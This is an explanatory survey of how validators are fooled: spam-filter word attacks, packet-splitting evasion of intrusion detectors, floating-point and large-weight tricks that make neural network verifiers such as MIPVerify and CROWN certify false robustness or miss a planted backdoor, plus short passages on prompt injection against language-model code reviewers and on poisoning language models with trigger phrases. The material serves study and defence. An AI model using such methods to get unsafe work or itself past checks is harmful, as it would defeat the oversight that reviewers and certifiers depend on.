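# How the tools that check neural networks and software can be attacked and fooled

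## What validators do and how they can be attacked

Validators are automated procedures whose results determine whether a system or its operators accept an input, a model or a piece of code. Spam filters and antivirus programs are familiar examples. Neural networks have led to new kinds, such as programs that try to prove something about a network before anyone relies on it, models that screen another model's inputs, and language models that grade work or review code. Organisations use validators mostly because they have too much material for people to check. This also makes validators worth attacking, since whatever gets past one may never be checked again.

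### The parts of a validator

A validator takes something in, applies a rule to it, produces a verdict and triggers an action. In a spam filter, an email goes in. The rule is often naive Bayes, a method that adds up evidence from the words of the message. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, give the score as

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

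The first term reflects how common spam is overall, and the sum runs over the words. A word that appears in 2% of legitimate messages and 0.2% of spam contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3. If the total exceeds a threshold, the verdict is "spam", and the action might be to delete the message, move it to a folder or just flag it. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent, so a word counts for the same amount wherever it appears.

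Raising the threshold causes more false acceptances (passing what the filter should stop) but fewer false rejections (stopping what it should pass).

Formal verifiers try to prove that a stated property of a neural network holds for every input in some region. A verifier is sound if every property it says holds does hold, and complete if it proves every property that holds. A counterexample is an input in the region for which the property fails. Learned detectors are trained models that label inputs as acceptable or suspect. They include most spam filters and many malware detectors. Model scanners search files that contain trained models for malicious code or planted behaviour. Judge models are language models that grade or compare the outputs of people or other models. Automated code reviewers approve or object to proposed changes to a program, sometimes before a human reviewer does and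 sometimes instead of one.

A proof and a good test score are very different grounds for acceptance. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that an engineer whose tests find n failures knows only that at least n exist. Security requires an upper bound on the number of failures, which testing cannot provide.

### Adversarial examples, access and backdoors

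An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. Researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a texture that made a Google image classifier label it a rifle from any angle. More often, the alteration is too slight for a person to notice.

Since "slight" is vague, much of the research replaces it with a distance. The perturbation ball around an input x contains every input x′ within a stated distance ε (epsilon) of it: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. For example, the distance between two pictures can be the largest change in any one colour value, on the usual scale of whole numbers from 0 to 255. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. If ε is 8, each value can take up to 17 settings, so the ball holds as many as 17^3072 pictures, a number with 3,780 digits and far too many to test. Researchers are therefore interested in robustness certificates. A robustness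 certificate is issued for one input and guarantees that the classification is the same throughout that input's ball.

However, researchers use the ball for convenience, and Goodfellow and Papernot call the usual choice "somewhat arbitrary". Researchers keep ε small because people agree that everything so close to the original belongs to the same class, but the region where the class stays constant is presumably larger and less regular. It is also impossible to list in advance all the inputs that should have a ball around them.

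Attackers differ in how much they know about a validator. A white-box attacker knows all of its internals and, against a spam filter, could look up which words count most strongly as legitimate. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the answers, for instance by mailing test messages to an account behind the same filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek considered perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption and studied how much an attacker could learn from the outside. They found efficient methods for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, which add up weights and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes filters are linear classifiers, so keeping their weights secret protects them less than one might hope.

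In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the particular defence. For example, if spammers pad messages with common English words and a filter's developers make it ignore those words, an adaptive attacker pads with uncommon words instead. Resisting old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new defence works. Goodfellow and Papernot give the example of a model that withstands the fast gradient sign method, which computes adversarial examples quickly in one step, but is fooled by slower methods that search more thoroughly.

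A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model to appear only under a chosen condition. In 2025 researchers at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute planted backdoors in language models by adding 250 documents to their training data. The models then produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A test that doesn't include the phrase would not reveal the backdoor.

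### Four ways to fail

A validator with a faultless rule can still fail if the object it checks differs from the object somebody uses. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed this for intrusion detection systems, which watch copies of network traffic for signs of an attack. One such sign was the string "phf", the name of a web server program that attackers often exploited. The attacker sends the request one character per packet and mixes in extra packets that the server will discard but the monitor will accept. The server reassembles "phf", but the monitor reassembles a longer string in which those three letters are no longer adjacent, so it raises no alarm. Identifying the server's operating system would not fully solve the problem, because a server also drops packets when it runs out of memory, which the monitor cannot easily detect. Ptacek and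 Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems, and all four were vulnerable to each of their attacks.

Spammers exploited the same gap. *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) shows spam that used an invisible table to arrange fragments into words, so the recipient saw a whole word where the message's source had only pieces. With neural networks, the gap is between the network's mathematical definition, which a formal verifier usually analyzes, and the deployed network, which runs on particular hardware and software with rounded arithmetic.

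Other attacks leave the object unchanged and look for an input on which the rule errs. A rule's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how easy such an input is to find. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. With both set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam. But it relied much more on single features. Its most legitimate-looking feature alone supplied 63% of what the median blocked spam needed to pass, against 13% for naive Bayes. A heavily weighted feature helps only an attacker who has enough access to find it. When the attacker had to guess good words without any answers from the filter, naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat.

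An attacker may also mount an availability attack, which makes a validator refuse good inputs, abstain or stall until the system stops being useful. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes an experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam. The share of messages labelled as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. At 67%, a third of the messages the filter caught were legitimate, and few people would keep using such a filter.

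The harm from a stalled validator depends on what the validator controls. Ptacek and Newsham distinguish fail-open systems, which stop protecting when they crash, from fail-closed ones, which block everything. A network monitor that only watches traffic is inherently fail-open, so an attacker who crashes it can proceed as if it were not there. A firewall that fails closed blocks legitimate users along with the attacker. If a monitor can cut connections by itself, an attacker may also trick it into cutting off legitimate users.

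Finally, a validator is software that handles material from people who may be hostile, and attackers can abuse its code or permissions even if they don't care about its verdict. Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* cites a buffer overflow in a component of Symantec's Norton AntiSpam, which meant that installing the filter gave attackers a way in. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory, which sometimes lets an attacker run their own code. Validators that use language models can be abused without a memory bug, through prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the material under review that the model takes as an instruction. If an automated code reviewer has permission to read passwords or merge changes, a comment in the submitted code may be enough to make it use that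 permission for the attacker.

### What free retries do to an error rate

Validators usually come with an error rate, which describes a single attempt, so an attacker who can retry has a better chance of getting through than that rate suggests. If a check wrongly accepts a fraction p of independent attempts, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 100, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and it passes 95% after 299 attempts. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the probability for 100 attempts to under 10%, but it is back to 63% after 1,000 attempts. An attacker who can retry freely therefore needs only about ten times as many attempts to defeat a check with a tenth of the error rate.

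The harm done by the attacks a validator misses depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Spammers need many messages to get through, so a filter that stops 99% of spam works well. But stopping 99% of malicious code changes may achieve very little, because one accepted change can be all the attacker needs.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is not true against a deterministic check. Someone who submits the same rejected file a hundred times gets a hundred rejections. Small variations on the file are not independent either, because they tend to share whatever caused the first rejection. So 63% may be far too high for an attacker who varies the file blindly. The formula is more accurate for a judge model that samples its answers at random, because the same submission can get different verdicts. A deterministic check also has a disadvantage for the defender, because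 an input that passes once will pass every copy of the check every time until somebody changes the rule.

A validator can also be much easier to fool than the independent case suggests, because an attacker can learn from each answer. A lock with a four-digit code may take 10,000 guesses if it only opens or stays shut. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, 40 guesses are enough. An attacker can often get this kind of partial feedback even from a validator that answers only yes or no.

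### One spam filter against another

John Graham-Cumming wrote POPFile, a free program that sorts email using naive Bayes. He presented two attacks on it at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, hoping the filter would associate some of them with legitimate email. He reported that only 0.04% of these messages got through.

For the second attack he added feedback. Each message again contained random words, but also a web bug, which is a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches when it displays the message. The fetch told him that the message had arrived, and he then trained a second filter on the message's words. Like POPFile, this filter was Bayesian. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

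Lowd and Meek saw that if this method's messages are all blocked, the attacker learns almost nothing. Their procedure starts from one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. The attacker changes the accepted message into the blocked one a word at a time, submitting each version, until the verdict flips. This yields a message that is only just blocked. The attacker then adds a single candidate word to it and submits it again. If the message now passes, the word counts as legitimate; if not, the attacker discards the word and tries the next. Each verdict therefore reveals something about one word. A refinement ranks the words by strength. With these queries, adding 30 words got half of the previously blocked spam past either filter. Without queries, the best word lists needed up to 150 words. Adding words picked at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam,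 partly because so much spam already contained random words.

Spam filters differ in how easily added words fool them. Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of one short spam message, each padded with a different selection of 200 common English words. SpamBayes passed all 1,000 as legitimate, and CRM114 passed none. The SpamBayes result may overstate the danger, because the test used a single base message and, as Graham-Cumming notes, critics objected to its sparse headers, which real filters rely on heavily.

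Graham-Cumming considered his 2004 attack impractical and easy to stop by not loading remote images. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, reported that Microsoft's Outlook Express soon blocked them by default for senders outside the user's address book. Frequent retraining also helped in Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests. Wittel and Wu thought the attack not worthwhile against a single user but possibly useful against a large group with the same configuration, where the attacker can search once and reuse the words on everybody. An attacker can also find useful words without feedback from the filter. In *spam classification breaker*, a message to a programmers' mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that he had also collected uncommon words from public web pages and posts connected with his own email address. His filter treated about 40% of them as purely legitimate. This method worked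 less well than sending the 10,000 messages, but it required sending none.

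## How a formal verifier proves a property of a network

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. To prove that the classification of an image x₀ is robust, a formal verifier must show that the same class has the highest score everywhere in the perturbation ball. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, express this with a margin L(x), the score of class t minus the highest score of any other class:

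L(x) = y_t(x) − max_{i ≠ t} y_i(x)

L(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

Here t is the class the network assigns to x₀, so the network can be robust at x₀ even if it misclassifies x₀. A verifier can settle the question by finding the smallest margin in the ball. If that margin is positive, the network is robust at x₀. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

Verifiers try to prove that whenever an input x satisfies a condition P, the output f(x) satisfies a condition Q. The oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five measurements and give one of five pieces of advice. The system's engineers required, for example, that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network not advise "clear of conflict".

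A verifier checks a property and returns "holds", "fails" or "unknown". It is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold, and complete if it reports "holds" for every property that does. Neither is much use alone, since a program that always returns "holds" is complete and one that always returns "unknown" is sound. If a system accepts only what its verifier has proved, unsoundness leads to false acceptances and incompleteness to false rejections.

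Completeness usually assumes unlimited time. The French verifier PyRAT is complete for a common type of network because it always reaches a true or false result "given enough time", according to its developers' entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

### Bounding the output

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual activation function in this field is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged (the neuron is active) and replaces a negative one with 0 (the neuron is inactive). Here is a network with two such neurons:

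h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = 0.3 − h1 − h2

Suppose x1 and x2 each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the property to prove is y > 0. At most one of h1 and h2 can be above zero, so y is 0.3 minus the difference between the inputs. The inputs differ by at most 0.2, so the true minimum of y is 0.1 and the property holds. But a verifier needs a method that also works on networks too large to understand by looking at them.

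The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. In this network, x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 0.2. That gives y ≥ 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is too low to prove the property. The method is sound because each range contains every value the neuron can take, but it ignores how the neurons are related. y could reach −0.1 only if x1 exceeded x2 by 0.2 and x2 also exceeded x1 by 0.2, which is impossible.

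Ranges that are too wide can only stop a verifier from proving some properties that hold, but ranges that are too narrow make it unsound, meaning that it can wrongly report that a property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a tool called SobolBox, which estimates the range of the output by sampling inputs and searching near the most extreme results. Because it may miss the true extremes, its developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". An attacker might find an input that the samples missed and that violates the property.

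Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds than intervals and is still sound. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a version called CROWN, and a method called DeepPoly is similar. If a neuron's sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

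The verifier finds a lower bound on y by working backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is negative and with its lower line if the coefficient is positive, until only a linear function of the inputs, a·x + b, remains. If each input can move by at most ε from its value in the original input x₀, the minimum is a·x₀ + b − ε Σ|aᵢ|, which takes almost no time to compute.

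For the network above, the upper lines are h1 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1 and h2 ≤ 0.5(x2 − x1) + 0.1. Adding them cancels the inputs and gives h1 + h2 ≤ 0.2, so y ≥ 0.1. Linear relaxation therefore proves the property, which intervals could not do.

However, linear relaxation can fail to prove a property that holds. Suppose the output were instead y = 0.05 − h1 + h2 + (x1 − x2). Since h1 − h2 always equals x1 − x2, y is always 0.05. But even the best choice of lines gives only y ≥ −0.05. When x1 = x2, both neurons output 0, but the lines allow h1 to be 0.1 while h2 is 0. No choice of α can fix this, because the method relaxes each neuron separately. Jia and Rinard cite work by Salman and colleagues that suggests an inherent barrier to tight bounds for a broad family of such methods.

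Methods that only compute bounds are incomplete, but they are much faster than exact ones. Zhang and colleagues could compute a bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They note that Reluplex, an exact method, can take several hours to find the smallest change that fools a network with 300 neurons.

The 2026 competition gives some idea of how many proofs these methods miss. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples and then tried linear relaxation once, without dividing the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the 1,182 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982. The comparison is a little unfair because SuperSimple entered 17 benchmarks rather than 24 and ran without a graphics processor.

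### Exact encodings

Exact methods keep both cases of every ReLU instead of replacing them with lines. One approach is to write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe an encoding that gives each ReLU a switch d, which is 0 or 1, and an extra variable s:

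z = h − s, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h ≤ M(1 − d), s ≤ M′d

If d is 0, then s must be 0 and h equals z, so the neuron is active. If d is 1, then h must be 0 and the neuron is inactive. M must be at least as large as the largest possible value of z, and M′ at least as large as the largest possible value of −z. The verifier can use intervals to find these constants, which are both 0.2 in the original two-neuron network.

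The solver then looks for the smallest y over all inputs and switch settings. With one neuron active and the other inactive, the minimum is 0.1. Both neurons can have the same setting only when x1 = x2, which makes y 0.3. The overall minimum is therefore 0.1, and the property holds. MIPVerify, the verifier that Jia and Rinard studied, passes such problems to a commercial solver called Gurobi.

Another approach uses SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The user gives the solver the network, the allowed inputs and the negation of the property, which here is y ≤ 0. Any values that satisfy all of these constraints are a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds. The obvious way to encode each ReLU is as "active or inactive", but with n ReLUs the solver may have to try 2ⁿ combinations.

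Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reduced this work by postponing the choice between active and inactive cases. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. It keeps a trial value for every variable and lets some values temporarily violate their ReLUs, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a ReLU only if it has to repair that ReLU too often. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs and so 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a 91-digit number that is far too large to try them all.

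### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues also argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think this is impossible.

Their argument turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT one has to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as

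1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

Each clause has the value 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The values of n clauses add up to n only if every clause is true. A fast way to decide whether the network's output can reach n would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange agreed with the conclusion but found two flaws in the proof. It mishandled inputs strictly between 0 and 1, and it assumed that a counterexample can be written down with a reasonable number of digits. They repaired the proof by guessing which ReLUs are active instead of guessing the input, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

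These results concern the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that in practice their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs, which reduced the search by an order of magnitude or more.

### Branch and bound

The best current verifiers use a method called branch and bound, which combines splitting with bounds that are quick to compute. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If that doesn't prove the property, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It drops the cases it has proved and keeps splitting the others until none are left or it finds a counterexample.

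In the original two-neuron network, splitting on whether x1 ≥ x2 is enough even with plain intervals. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 0.2, so y ≥ 0.1. The case x1 < x2 is symmetric. The same split also works for the modified network, where linear relaxation failed, because in each case the inputs cancel and y = 0.05. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because, once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is linear and a linear program can find its exact minimum.

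A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving the ranges of x1 and x2 produces four boxes, and interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 0.1 in each. This suits networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. But halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so for large networks verifiers tend to split on neurons.

Splitting on a neuron may not improve the bound unless the verifier applies the split to the rest of the network. Suppose a verifier treats the first neuron as active but still computes the range of h2 from the original inputs. It again finds that h2 can be as high as 0.2, so its interval bound is still −0.1. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how β-CROWN avoids this problem using Lagrange multipliers. Suppose g(x) is a linear lower bound on y, and the split gives the case x1 − x2 ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β(x1 − x2) never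 raises g within that case. The minimum of g(x) − β(x1 − x2) over the whole ball is therefore a valid lower bound on y for the case, and the verifier searches for the β that makes this bound highest.

The choice of which neuron to split also affects how many problems a verifier can solve. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave two existing verifiers a lookahead strategy for choosing splits, and the verifiers solved up to 57% more problems.

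α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once. In the main track of the 2026 competition it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. But it can still run out of time, even on image classifiers that researchers have specifically trained to be provably robust. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 attempts on six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, of which 2,994, or about 5%, ran out of time. On the worst network the share was 14.33%. That network classified 85.37% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60.28%. When a complete verifier runs out of time, its user is no better off than with an incomplete one that answers "don't know".

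### What the user must trust besides the mathematics

A user has to trust that the specification describes what they care about. One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, concerns small networks that classify sentences, such as medical questions to a chatbot. Its developers suggest using verified networks as filters for larger systems. They generated rewordings of each sentence, converted each rewording into a list of 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. A proof covers every point in the box, but an attacker may find a rewording that falls outside it.

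Even a sensible specification is easy to write down wrongly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that in VNN-LIB, the usual format, users must negate the property by hand, and that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. If the user forgets one of the wrong classes, the proof doesn't rule out the network's answer changing to that class. If the user swaps a lower and an upper limit, no input satisfies the conditions, and a sound verifier will correctly report no counterexample, whatever the network does.

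The verifier must then read the files as the author intended. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. The networks come in ONNX, a format with no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation defines convolution, a basic operation in image classifiers, in one sentence, without a proper mathematical specification.

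The solver is a complicated program that may have bugs. Users can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't check a bare claim that no counterexample exists this way. Most proofs also assume exact real numbers, while solvers and networks use rounded arithmetic, and this difference matters most when the margin is tiny.

Finally, the model the verifier checked must match the model people run. Developers usually convert a network to ONNX before verifying it, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified. The proof may not apply if developers then deploy the original network, or run the converted one with software that reorders its calculations.

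## Rounding errors that make a proof false

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but the verifier and the network both round the result of almost every operation. The rounding errors are normally far too small to matter, so an attacker has to find or build a case where they change the verdict.

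### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits. It rounds 1,000 + 1 to 1,000, so (1,000 + 1) − 1,000 gives 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1.

Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. It can represent every whole number up to 2^53, which is about nine quadrillion, but only the even ones between 2^53 and 2^54. Since 2^53 + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, the computer has to round it, and the default rule gives 2^53. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this example to show that floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the result can depend on how the computer groups the terms:

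(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

Single precision, a 32-bit format common in neural networks, keeps only 24 binary digits, so the same rounding error occurs at 2^24. The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right, is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

Each neuron adds up many products, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order of the additions. Different programs use different orders, partly because graphics processors do many additions in parallel, so two correct programs can compute slightly different scores for the same network and input. Jia and Rinard demonstrated the effect of rounding by changing one pixel of an image by up to a millionth of its range. No ReLU switched between active and inactive, so the scores would have changed linearly in exact arithmetic, but they jumped irregularly.

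The SMT solvers people use on neural networks also work with rounded arithmetic because it is faster, although SMT solvers can in principle reason about exact numbers. Most mixed-integer solvers round too. Researchers had noticed that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong answers on large benchmarks, but according to Jia and Rinard, nobody had yet tried to cause such errors systematically.

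A proof can be false because the verifier miscalculated what the mathematical network does, or because the deployed network behaves differently from the mathematical one.

### Who supplies the network

Jia and Rinard consider two threat models. In the first, the attacker can choose only the inputs to a fixed network. In the second, the attacker also chooses the network's architecture and weights.

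An attacker who writes the network can apparently make it do anything, but may still need it to pass verification. Jia and Rinard point out that somebody might use a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. A buyer who can't tell from the weights what a network will do might accept it because it passed, which gives the seller a reason to build one that passes but lacks the property being checked. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, expect concerns about AI safety to lead to official requirements. If a certification authority checks these with a verifier, fooling the verifier could get an unsafe system certified.

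Both are arguments about how people might use verifiers, not reports of fraud. Still, this threat model matters because a proof is most useful to someone who doesn't trust the supplier. It also gives the attacker much more power than choosing only inputs would, because an attacker who chooses the weights can make a rounding error as consequential as they like instead of relying on the errors the network happens to produce.

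### Attacking MIPVerify with inputs alone

Jia and Rinard trained small image classifiers to be robust, using two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Each network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and two ordinary layers. The networks were provably robust on 94.63% of the MNIST test images and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 ones. The perturbation balls allowed pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, to change by up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

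The attack looks for an image that MIPVerify only just verifies as robust. Such images exist for any continuous network that is robust at some input and doesn't put everything in one class. The smallest margin in the ball around an image changes continuously as the image changes. It is positive for a robust image and negative for an image of another class, so somewhere between them it is positive but as close to zero as the attacker likes.

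The attack has three steps:

1. Take a test image that MIPVerify calls robust and dim it by multiplying every pixel by a number α between 0 and 1. Search for an α at which MIPVerify still reports robustness, but no longer does so if α falls by less than 10⁻⁷. Call the resulting image x₀.

2. Find the image x₁ in the ball around x₀ with almost the smallest margin. To do this, ask MIPVerify to prove that the margin always exceeds some number τ instead of zero. If τ is slightly above the true minimum, the proof fails and MIPVerify returns a counterexample, which serves as x₁. A binary search narrows τ down to within 10⁻⁷.

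3. Run x₁ through the real network while adding random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to one small patch of pixels at a time. Keep a change if it lowers the margin that the network actually computes, and never leave the ball. After up to 1,000 passes over the image, the margin may fall below zero, which means that the class has changed.

The attacker thus relies on MIPVerify for most of the attack, using it to locate both the edge of the robust region and the weakest point in the ball. The random changes in step 3 barely affect the mathematical network, but they change how the sums round.

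Jia and Rinard attacked five implementations of convolution available through PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. MIPVerify was slow, so they used only 32 images from each dataset. The table gives the number of images for which they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out.

| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, ordinary processor | 2 | 16 |
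| PyTorch's default, ordinary processor | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd, graphics processor | 7 | 25 |

They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82. Success depended mainly on how small a margin the first two steps had reached. In 35 cases the real network's margin at x₁ was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the attack worked in all of them. In 18 of those 35, rounding had already changed the class of x₁, so the third step wasn't needed. Many attacks failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before finding a small enough margin.

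The practical danger from this attack seems limited. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, which is far too coarse for changes of 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the attacker must be able to feed numbers directly to the network. The attacker also gains little, since a slightly dimmer x₀ would have had a genuine counterexample anyway. But the attack does refute the claim that a complete verifier's proofs have no exceptions.

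Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, also object that Jia and Rinard broke guarantees only for images they had dimmed themselves. The adversarial image lies outside the ball around the original test image. Jin and colleagues therefore started from unaltered MNIST images, moved each one towards another class until the network's answer changed, and measured the distance. They then ran a verifier on a ball of exactly that radius, which a sound verifier should never certify. A mixed-integer verifier using Gurobi wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.83%) on an ordinarily trained network. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) on a tiny network that distinguished zeros from ones.

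These rates probably overstate the problem, because Jin and colleagues measured the distances in floating point too, so some of the images may lie just outside the ball. They also tried a stricter test, though not on neural networks, which counts a success only if the true distance is certain to be within the radius. On linear classifiers of digits, this test cut the highest success rate from 23.24% to 0.16%.

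### Choosing weights that mislead CROWN

Jia and Rinard's input attack didn't work on CROWN, the incomplete verifier based on linear relaxation. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones, all of which MIPVerify had accepted. CROWN's bounds are loose, so it can prove robustness only when there is some margin, and on an ordinary network that margin is usually larger than the rounding error.

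An attacker who chooses the weights can remove this protection. Jia and Rinard exploited a shortcut that verifiers typically take for speed. If a verifier can show that a layer's ReLUs are active throughout the ball, it can treat the layer as linear there and multiply its weights into the next layer's. The merged calculation is mathematically the same as the original but rounds differently.

They built a small network with random weights for images of 13 by 13 pixels. They chose the biases so that every ReLU in the early layers was always active. These layers fed a single neuron u, whose bias they set as high as possible without ever making it active. In exact arithmetic, its sum is therefore zero at the worst input in the ball. The network's two class scores were u and the constant 10⁻⁷. Since u is always 0 in exact arithmetic, the class with the constant score always wins, and CROWN reported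 the network as robust.

In the deployed network, layer-by-layer rounding can push u above 10⁻⁷, which changes the class. Because the early layers are linear, the attacker can calculate which corner of the ball brings u closest to activating, then try small random changes around it. Jia and Rinard found adversarial inputs for all five implementations.

Scores this close together would look suspicious, but the attacker can multiply them by 10⁷ and limit the results to the range −2 to 2. A rounding error then produces a visible difference between ordinary-looking scores. A factor of 10⁷ would also stand out, so the attacker can spread it over several layers that each multiply by 10.

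### A backdoor that the solver cannot see

Zombori and colleagues used very large weights to make a mixed-integer solver lose a whole term. Their simplest network has one input x between 0 and 1. With one of their settings, its main neurons are

A = ReLU(x − 0.5)

B = ReLU(1 − 3A)

C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1)

where ω is a huge number such as 10¹⁷. If x is at most 0.5, then A is 0, B is 1 and C is ω − ω + 1 = 1. If x is even slightly above 0.5, B is less than 1, ωB − ω is a large negative number, and C is 0. The network puts inputs with C = 1 in one class and inputs with C = 0 in another.

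The network adds the bias, 1, last, so it calculates C correctly. But if the solver adds the 1 to ω before subtracting ω, rounding removes the 1. The solver then calculates C as 0 for every input, and the verifier treats the network as having only one class. The attacker can't control the order of the solver's calculations, which depends on the solver's often secret methods. Even so, when Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of settings with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

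Zombori and colleagues then used the construction as a switch inside a real classifier. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake had verified this MNIST network at ε = 0.1 in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which introduced MIPVerify. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certified the rest. Zombori and colleagues added a backdoor that activates when the top left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image, exceeds 0.05. The network then adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. The altered network holds two copies of its class scores, one of them shifted by a place. The switch suppresses the original copy when the backdoor is active and the shifted copy when it isn't.

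An attacker can trigger the backdoor in any test image by changing a single pixel by just over 0.05, which is well inside the ball, so MIPVerify should have found adversarial examples for 100% of the images. It again reported 4.38%. The backdoored network had the same accuracy on the test images as the original, 98.11%, so ordinary testing would not have raised suspicion either.

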